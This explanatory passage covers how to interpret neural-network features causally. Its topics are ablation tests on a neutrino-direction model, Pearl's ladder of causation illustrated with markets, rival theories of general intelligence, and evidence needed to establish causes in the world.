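A third feature appeared to represent brightness. When the researchers grouped events by total charge, the feature's average value rose almost steadily with charge, with a correlation of 0.92. But for single events, it distinguished high from low charge with an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. A small rise in the average can give a high correlation across groups even when values vary so much within each group that the feature is of little use for judging a single event. The researchers did not accept the feature as a measure of brightness.

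### Removing and writing features

To test whether the direction head used the bright-clean feature, the researchers set the feature to zero, decoded the result and passed it to the head. As controls, they removed 20 other features that were active about as often. They counted a feature as causal only if removing it raised the direction error by at least 0.05°. The effect also had to exceed the control average by two standard deviations and be larger for the relevant class of events than for others.

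Removing the bright-clean feature raised the error by 0.034°, about the same as the 0.024° for the controls. The feature had no detectable effect in the other three runs either.

The researchers also tried patching, which they call writing. They copied bright-clean values from clean events into auxiliary-dominated events, and the auxiliary feature's values from auxiliary-dominated events into clean ones. Neither change affected the direction error more than the controls did.

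Removing all 194 features in the clean group together changed the error by only −0.02°, while removing control sets of the same size typically raised it by more than seven degrees. This is evidence against the explanation that losing one feature makes no difference because many others carry the same information. The result held in three of the four runs. In the fourth, removing the group caused an error of about 10° because it happened to include a feature that the reconstruction depended on.

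These figures measure the average change in error, so movements towards and away from the true direction can cancel out. Some predictions may therefore have moved without becoming better or worse on average. For the same reason, the 56° turn from replacing the whole vector isn't directly comparable with the 0.034° change in error.

The brightness feature provides a better comparison because the researchers measured it on the same scale. Removing it raised the direction error by between 11.6° and 14.8° across the four runs, even though the feature had failed the test for brightness. The error rose whether they increased or decreased the feature's value, producing a V-shaped dose-response curve. The head therefore doesn't appear to treat a higher value as "more light". The researchers think the feature helps keep the summary vector in its normal form.

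Another possibility is that changing this feature produces unnatural vectors. The feature was active on about 41% of events, but the controls excluded features active on more than 30%, so a random change of the same size would be a better control.

### What the direction head responds to

The SAE might have split the vector into features that don't suit the direction head. The researchers therefore trained four more SAEs to preserve the head's output. Two were trained only for this and had 16 and 11 features whose removal affected the direction, but neither had a recognisable bright-clean feature. The other two were also trained to reconstruct the vector. Each had a bright-clean feature with an AUROC of about 0.87, but it was not among the six features that affected the direction. None of the features that affected the direction passed the tests for a physical concept.

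The researchers also looked for sensitive directions without using an SAE. For each event, let J be the table of derivatives of the predicted direction with respect to the 256 numbers in the summary vector. A small step v then changes the prediction by about Jv. Averaging the squared length of this change over events gives

average of ‖Jv‖² = vᵀMv, where M = average of JᵀJ

The leading eigenvector of M is the direction v in which a small step changes the prediction most on average. It accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on a separate set of events, and none of the validated features had a cosine above 0.15 with it. But for the median event, it captured essentially none. The average came mainly from a minority of events to which the head responded strongly, so this direction doesn't explain how the network handles a typical event.

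### A second head reads the same vector

The researchers then trained a second head to predict the size of the direction error for each event. They left PolarBERT and the direction head unchanged, so both heads received the same summary vector. The second head predicts log(1 + error in degrees), and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true errors.

Removing the bright-clean feature raised this prediction by 0.31, far more than removing the control features did. A rise of 0.31 multiplies (1 + error) by e^0.31 ≈ 1.36, so a predicted error of 10° would become about 14°. This is the expected direction, since an event that no longer looks bright and clean should seem harder to reconstruct. The result held in all four runs:

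| Bright-clean feature | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the confirmation set | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| AUROC after matching | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Change in direction error when removed | +0.034° | +0.029° | −0.039° | −0.011° |
| Change in predicted log error when removed | +0.310 | +0.193 | +0.295 | +0.612 |

The second head used the feature even in the run where the feature had failed the matching test. Removing the feature changed the predicted error but not the actual error, which makes sense given the two heads' tasks. A bright, clean event is easier to reconstruct because its pulses carry more information about the neutrino's path. The direction head can use that information without representing how easy the event is, but the second head has to distinguish easy events from hard ones to predict the error.

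Whether a network "uses" a feature therefore depends on which output the analyst examines. The researchers might have dismissed the bright-clean feature as irrelevant if they had tested only the direction head, or concluded that PolarBERT needs it to find a neutrino's direction if they had tested only the second head.

The auxiliary feature had a weaker effect on the second head. Removing it lowered the predicted error by 0.059 in the reference run, but by only 0.011 and 0.015 in the two other runs that had an equivalent feature. Removing the whole auxiliary group lowered the predicted error by 0.085 to 0.093 in every run, so the head probably gets this information from many features.

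The second head is also useful for selecting well-reconstructed events. The median direction error over all events was 51.3°. It fell to 20.2° when only the 20% of events with the highest total charge were kept, and to 3.2° when only the 20% with the lowest predicted error were kept. Named features explain only part of this success. In separating the best-reconstructed quarter of events from the worst, the second head reached an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for a classifier that used only pulse count, total charge, the two auxiliary measures and one direction angle.

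### Readable, used and real

Other systems also carry information that a particular output does not use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the object. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that matter to a probe with those that matter to the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both flipped between 13% and 27% of true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper difference in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing features used only by the probe never changed the model's top prediction.

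A feature can also have a large effect on several outputs without reflecting anything real. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) studied OmniLearned, a network trained on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The network correctly selected 80% of W-boson jets, but adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum, which should hardly matter, reduced that share to 54%.

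OmniLearned was trained on seven datasets, some of which left out faint particles that others kept. The network learned to treat a faint neutral particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. This artefact affected nine of its jet classifiers and a new head that the researchers trained to predict jet mass. The head's prediction changed by 10.6 GeV on average when the true mass changed by only 0.2 GeV.

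### Limits of the neutrino study

Some of the verdicts depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, although they did so before the relevant evaluation. With a cut-off of 0.74 instead of 0.75, the bright-clean feature would have passed in all four runs. With a cut-off of 0.70, the auxiliary feature would probably have passed in three runs instead of one. The contrast between the two heads depends much less on the thresholds. The bright-clean feature affected the direction error no more than the controls did, but even in the weakest run its effect on the predicted error was nearly ten times the required minimum of 0.02.

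The study covers a single trained PolarBERT, so retraining the network might change which features exist or which ones a head uses. It also doesn't show that training created the bright-clean feature. Brightness and the share of auxiliary pulses are simple properties of the input, and a PolarBERT with random weights might preserve them too. A linear probe recovered total charge slightly better before the network learned to predict directions (R² = 0.997) than after (0.960), so at least that information was present before this training.

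A missing feature is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information. The SAE for the final summary vector had no valid feature for an event's depth in the ice, but an SAE for the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986. Removing the second-layer feature hardly affected the predicted direction either, though later layers could have recovered the depth from the individual pulses.

All the events were simulated. According to Timiryasov and colleagues, only the IceCube collaboration can publish studies that use its real data. Bukhari and colleagues say the simulation varied the detector's uncertain properties, such as how the ice scatters light, from event to event. A feature is therefore less likely to reflect one particular set of assumptions, but it could still reflect an error common to all the simulations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues argue that their protocol would also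 work on real data. However, the matching would have to change, because nobody knows the true direction of a real neutrino.

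## Why most of this evidence is correlational

Removing the bright-clean feature changed one of the neutrino network's outputs. This is a causal result about the network, but it says nothing about what causes what in the ice. Pearl's ladder of causation, mentioned in the first section, helps to keep such claims apart. It has three rungs, which the imaginary share-price forecaster can illustrate:

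- Association: do shares tend to fall on the day after market stress was high?
- Intervention: would shares fall less if a central bank lowered the stress?
- Counterfactual: on one particular day stress was high, and shares fell the next day. Would they have fallen if stress had been low?

Let S be stress and R the next day's return. Association concerns p(R | S = s), the distribution of returns after days on which stress happened to be s. Intervention concerns p(R | do(S = s)), the distribution after someone has set stress to s. The two can differ because high-stress days also differ from other days in news, trading volume and much else. A counterfactual requires even more, because it concerns one particular day and holds fixed everything about that day that a change in stress would not have affected. Without further assumptions, evidence about association can't answer questions about intervention,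 and neither kind of evidence can answer counterfactual questions.

| Test | Rung | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new seeds | Association | Which patterns the method finds again in the same data |
| Regression on a withheld observable | Association | How the factor and the observable vary together |
| Event window | Association, unless the timing is as good as random | How the factor differs around events |
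| Altered input | Intervention | How the input affects the factor inside the model |
| Change to the factor inside the model | Intervention | How the factor affects the model's output |

Retraining is an experiment in a narrow sense, because the analyst changes the seed and observes the effect on the factor. Random controls are also experiments in this sense, because they change the weights. But every run uses the same records, and nobody manipulated market stress to produce those records.

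### Different causes, same data

The argument that stability and external fit can't reveal causes has three premises:

1. Different causal structures can produce exactly the same joint distribution of everything that was recorded.
2. Training receives only a sample from that distribution, so it yields the same factors under all of those structures, apart from chance.
3. Seed stability and the fit to a withheld observable depend only on the training method and the recorded distribution, including the observable.

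It follows that neither result can tell the structures apart.

For example, imagine two markets in which all variables are Gaussian and both S and R have a variance of one. In the first market, stress lowers the next day's return:

R = −0.5S + noise

In the second, stress has no effect on returns. Bad news, N, raises stress and lowers returns:

S = 0.71N + noise, R = −0.71N + separate noise

The correlation between S and R is −0.5 in both markets, so their joint distribution is the same. A forecaster trained on S and R from either market will learn to lower its forecast by 0.5 for each unit of stress. A withheld measure of bank lending could track the stress factor equally well in both markets.

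Now suppose the analyst lowers the factor by one unit inside the network. The forecast rises by 0.5 for both markets. But if a central bank lowers actual stress by one unit, returns rise by 0.5 in the first market and stay the same in the second. The intervention on the network correctly measured how the network uses the factor, but not how stress affects returns in the second market.

Observational data can still rule out some causal explanations. For example, tomorrow's return can't cause today's stress. If the data included the news, the analyst could also check whether stress still predicts returns among days with similar news.

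### Three theories of general ability

Psychologists have argued about a real case of this problem for more than a century. Charles Spearman attributed the positive correlations between mental tests to a single general ability that affects every test. If test i has loading λᵢ on that ability and the tests share nothing else, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Any two columns of the correlation table are then proportional, and Spearman took this pattern as evidence for general ability.

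Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. Each die stood for a small ability, and a test score was the sum of several dice. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have l of them in common, their scores correlate at

r = l / √(n₁n₂)

Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. Of the dice, 109 belonged to one test each, and none of the other 36 belonged to more than five tests. One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 0.244. In a comparison set with a true general factor, the same pair correlated at 0.236. Across all pairs, the correlations in the two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that telling the sets apart would require a sample of more than a thousand people.

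Thomson and some students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although no general factor had produced them. Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle whether it exists.

A third explanation has neither a general ability nor shared components. According to van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, abilities may help one another to grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

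dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all j other than i

Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In their main simulation, there were 16 abilities, every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05, and each person's 16 limits were independent of one another. Solving the 16 equations gives

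xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T) / 1.05

where T is the sum of the person's limits. Because T is part of every score, all the scores correlate. In units of the variance of one limit, and leaving out the common divisor, two scores have a covariance of 0.2 + 0.2 + 16 × 0.04 = 1.04. Each has a variance of 1 + 0.4 + 0.64 = 2.04, so the correlation is 0.51. In a simulation of 1,000 people, van der Maas and colleagues found correlations close to 0.5, and a model with one factor fitted well. But T is only a total. One person may have a high T because of memory and another because of language.

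A single general ability with a loading of 0.71 on every test gives the same correlations. Since the limits are Gaussian and the final scores are linear in them, the whole distribution of scores is the same too. Overlapping small abilities can also come very close, because if each test draws on a random 51% of a large pool of them, any two tests will correlate at about 0.51. An analyst would find essentially the same factor in all three cases. It would reappear in new samples and could predict school grades equally well.

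The theories differ in what happens when someone changes an ability:

| Theory | What the factor is | Effect of improving one component |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | A common cause of all the scores | Improving a skill specific to one test raises only that test |
| Overlapping small abilities | A summary of what the tests share | Improving one small ability raises every test that uses it |
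| Mutual reinforcement | A summary of abilities that helped one another grow | Raising one limit by 1 eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19 |

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts temperature with an economic index. Several poor thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises many numbers but doesn't cause any of them.

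Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory is not a real alternative to Spearman's. In the theory's later form, every small ability, or "bond", can contribute to any test, so Tredoux argues that the bonds are general ability cut into pieces. Thomson claimed that the pattern of correlations arises by chance, but on this argument it follows from how much of the pool of bonds each test is assumed to use. This is a good objection to the later theory. It is weaker against Thomson's 1916 dice model, in which no die contributed to more than half of the tests, and it doesn't affect mutual reinforcement. *Measuring mental capacity* describes Spearman's and Thomson's models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

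The equivalence does not always hold. If the helpful effects between abilities run in a circle, for example, no factor model gives the same correlations. Data on age can also help distinguish the theories. Mutual reinforcement takes time, so it should make the general factor stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in test results from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor became only slightly stronger up to about age ten, and much or all of that rise may have come from differences in the number of subtests. The paper therefore did not confirm mutual reinforcement, though it notes important limitations, and van der Maas and Kan later disputed the reasoning behind the test. Such data can narrow the choice between theories, but they are still associations.

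### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to research on language models. Their main example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusal from one layer's activations, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

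If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and this layer's effect may not extend to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal). The analyst might also take one successful jailbreak and find a change to the activations that would have made the model refuse. This answers a counterfactual question about that prompt but doesn't establish what would happen with others.

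Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and compared what each method could establish with what the wording implied. They judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit". The count depends on how they assigned everyday verbs to the rungs. They attribute the gaps to unsettled terminology, so the count measures loose wording rather than how many findings are wrong.

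A claim can also be too strong even when it is the same kind of claim as its evidence supports, such as a causal claim based on an intervention. Patching may show that one set of components can change a behaviour, but a different set could change it just as well. The first set could then be called "a circuit" for the behaviour, but not "the circuit".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for claims about a feature. The evidence in the last column comes partly from the paper's definitions and partly from the tests in earlier sections.

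| Level | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A decoder that beats a prediction made without the activations |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature accurately | R² above a stated level for that type of decoder |
| Identification | The method found the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | Planted features, or a theorem whose conditions hold |
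| Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activations | Unchanged behaviour after the replacement |
| Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removal or steering, with a check of the pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes how the network computes its output | Correct predictions about changes that were not used to build it |

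Shi and colleagues stress that meeting one of these levels does not imply meeting the one before it. A decoder may read a feature's values accurately even though the data don't determine the full dictionary. A reconstruction may preserve the output without reproducing the original computation. Likewise, removing the bright-clean feature changed the predicted error, though nobody had shown that its decoder direction matched the one the network uses.

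Retraining mainly tests whether a factor is identified, and reappearing across retrained models is necessary for that but not sufficient. Regression on an observable gives evidence about representation and accessibility. Even a mechanistically faithful explanation describes only the network, so a central bank with a perfect explanation of the share-price forecaster still could not tell from it which of the two markets it was dealing with.

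### How far the replies go

Event studies can arguably measure causal effects when the timing of events is as good as random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu distinguish random timing from random assignment. Under random assignment, chance determines which firms experience an event, so the other firms are a fair comparison group. Under random timing, event dates are unrelated to market conditions, as appears to be true of additions to the S&P 500. A factor that describes the whole market has no unaffected comparison group, so the analyst would usually have to rely on random timing.

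Random timing helps much less over long windows, where errors in the model of normal returns build up. Suppose the model's estimate of some firms' exposure to the market is off by 0.1, and the market earns 6% a year more than a safe investment. The estimated effect after three years will be wrong by about 1.8 percentage points, however many events the analyst averages. By comparison, one well-known study reported a three-year effect of −4% after mergers.

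With short windows and random timing, the analyst could show that bank failures cause the "market stress" factor to rise. This wouldn't establish which consequence of a failure, such as falling prices or heavier trading, the factor responds to, or whether stress itself affects returns.

Another reply is that interventions inside a network are exact experiments, because no unmeasured cause can differ between two runs on the same input. If the network has no random steps, comparing the runs even shows what it would have done on that one input without the intervention, whereas nobody can rerun a day on the stock market to make the same comparison.

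Joshi and colleagues are more cautious and place patching on the intervention rung, because a counterfactual also requires a statement of what stays fixed. For example, removing a component while holding its backups at their original values gives a different answer from letting the backups respond. Both answers are exact, but they answer different questions. The analyst must still rule out unused pathways and unnatural activations before claiming that the network normally works this way. The exactness supports a causal claim about the network, and the two markets show why that claim doesn't carry over to the world.

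Pragmatists reply that a factor only has to be useful. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should test methods on tasks where success would help with their ultimate goal, and judge the methods by the results. Some intelligence researchers similarly say that the general factor predicts success in education and work, whatever the factor turns out to be. This is a reasonable position for selecting students, because the scores predict equally well under all three theories. It isn't enough for a school that wants to improve every ability by training one, since only the mutual reinforcement theory predicts that the benefit will spread.

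Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task may not last when conditions change, and cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed on data unlike their training data. In their view, a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. Testing the method under many different conditions is a sound response for a pragmatist, and it is also one way to gather causal evidence.

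### Evidence about causes in the world

Testing whether stress affects returns requires a change in stress that is unrelated to the other causes of returns. The cleanest way to get one is to randomise. For instance, a school could choose pupils at random for memory training and later test whether their other abilities improved more than those of the remaining pupils. Central banks are unlikely to randomise market stress, but a technical failure in a payment system might serve as a natural experiment. If the failure raised stress by one unit and had no other effect, the next day's return would fall by 0.5 in the first market and would not change in the second.

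A real failure would probably have other effects, such as preventing some trades. Evidence from several kinds of disruption, each with different side effects, would therefore be more convincing than evidence from one.

Data from several environments can also separate the two markets. Suppose unreliable payment systems in another country double the variance of stress, while everything else works as before. In the first market, a regression of returns on stress still gives a slope of −0.5. In the second, the covariance is unchanged, so doubling the variance halves the slope to −0.25. This test works only if nothing else differs between the countries.

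The environments also have to vary the factors separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method could not separate the two, however many such texts it had. Methods for learning causal factors therefore typically need data from several different interventions.

A further test is to predict the result of an intervention that the model has never seen. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from human stem cells. Biologists had disabled one of 23 genes in each group of cells and measured the activity of many genes at several later times. The measurement destroys the cell, so each time point comes from different cells. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on data for 22 of the disabled genes, predicted the effects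 of disabling the remaining one, and repeated this for each gene.

In their model, some latent factors respond to the disabled genes and others don't. They prove that, under several conditions, the data determine each responsive factor up to order, scale and a constant shift. For d responsive factors, the proof requires at least 2d interventions besides a reference condition, because an intervention can change both the mean and the variance of the random input to each factor. So 22 interventions are enough for at most 11 responsive factors. The changes in mean and variance must also be varied enough. Each responsive factor needs an intervention that cuts it off from the factors that normally influence it, and gene activity must fully determine the latent state.

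On the genes that respond most, the model's predicted changes correlated at 0.69 with the real ones, compared with 0.62 for the best competing method. These are predictions about interventions in real cells, so they are much better causal evidence than a good fit to undisturbed cells. But they don't confirm the individual factors, because an elastic net, a penalised linear regression with no latent factors, was about as good at picking out the responding genes, scoring 0.625 against the model's 0.617.

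Jiang and colleagues could compare the learned factors with the true ones only on artificial images, where they knew each object's position, colour and other properties. On those images, a nonlinear regression on the responsive factors recovered the true ones with an R² of 0.96. Nobody knows the true factors in the cells, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold there. A more direct test would be to name a factor, predict which untried interventions will change it and which genes will respond as a result, and run those experiments.
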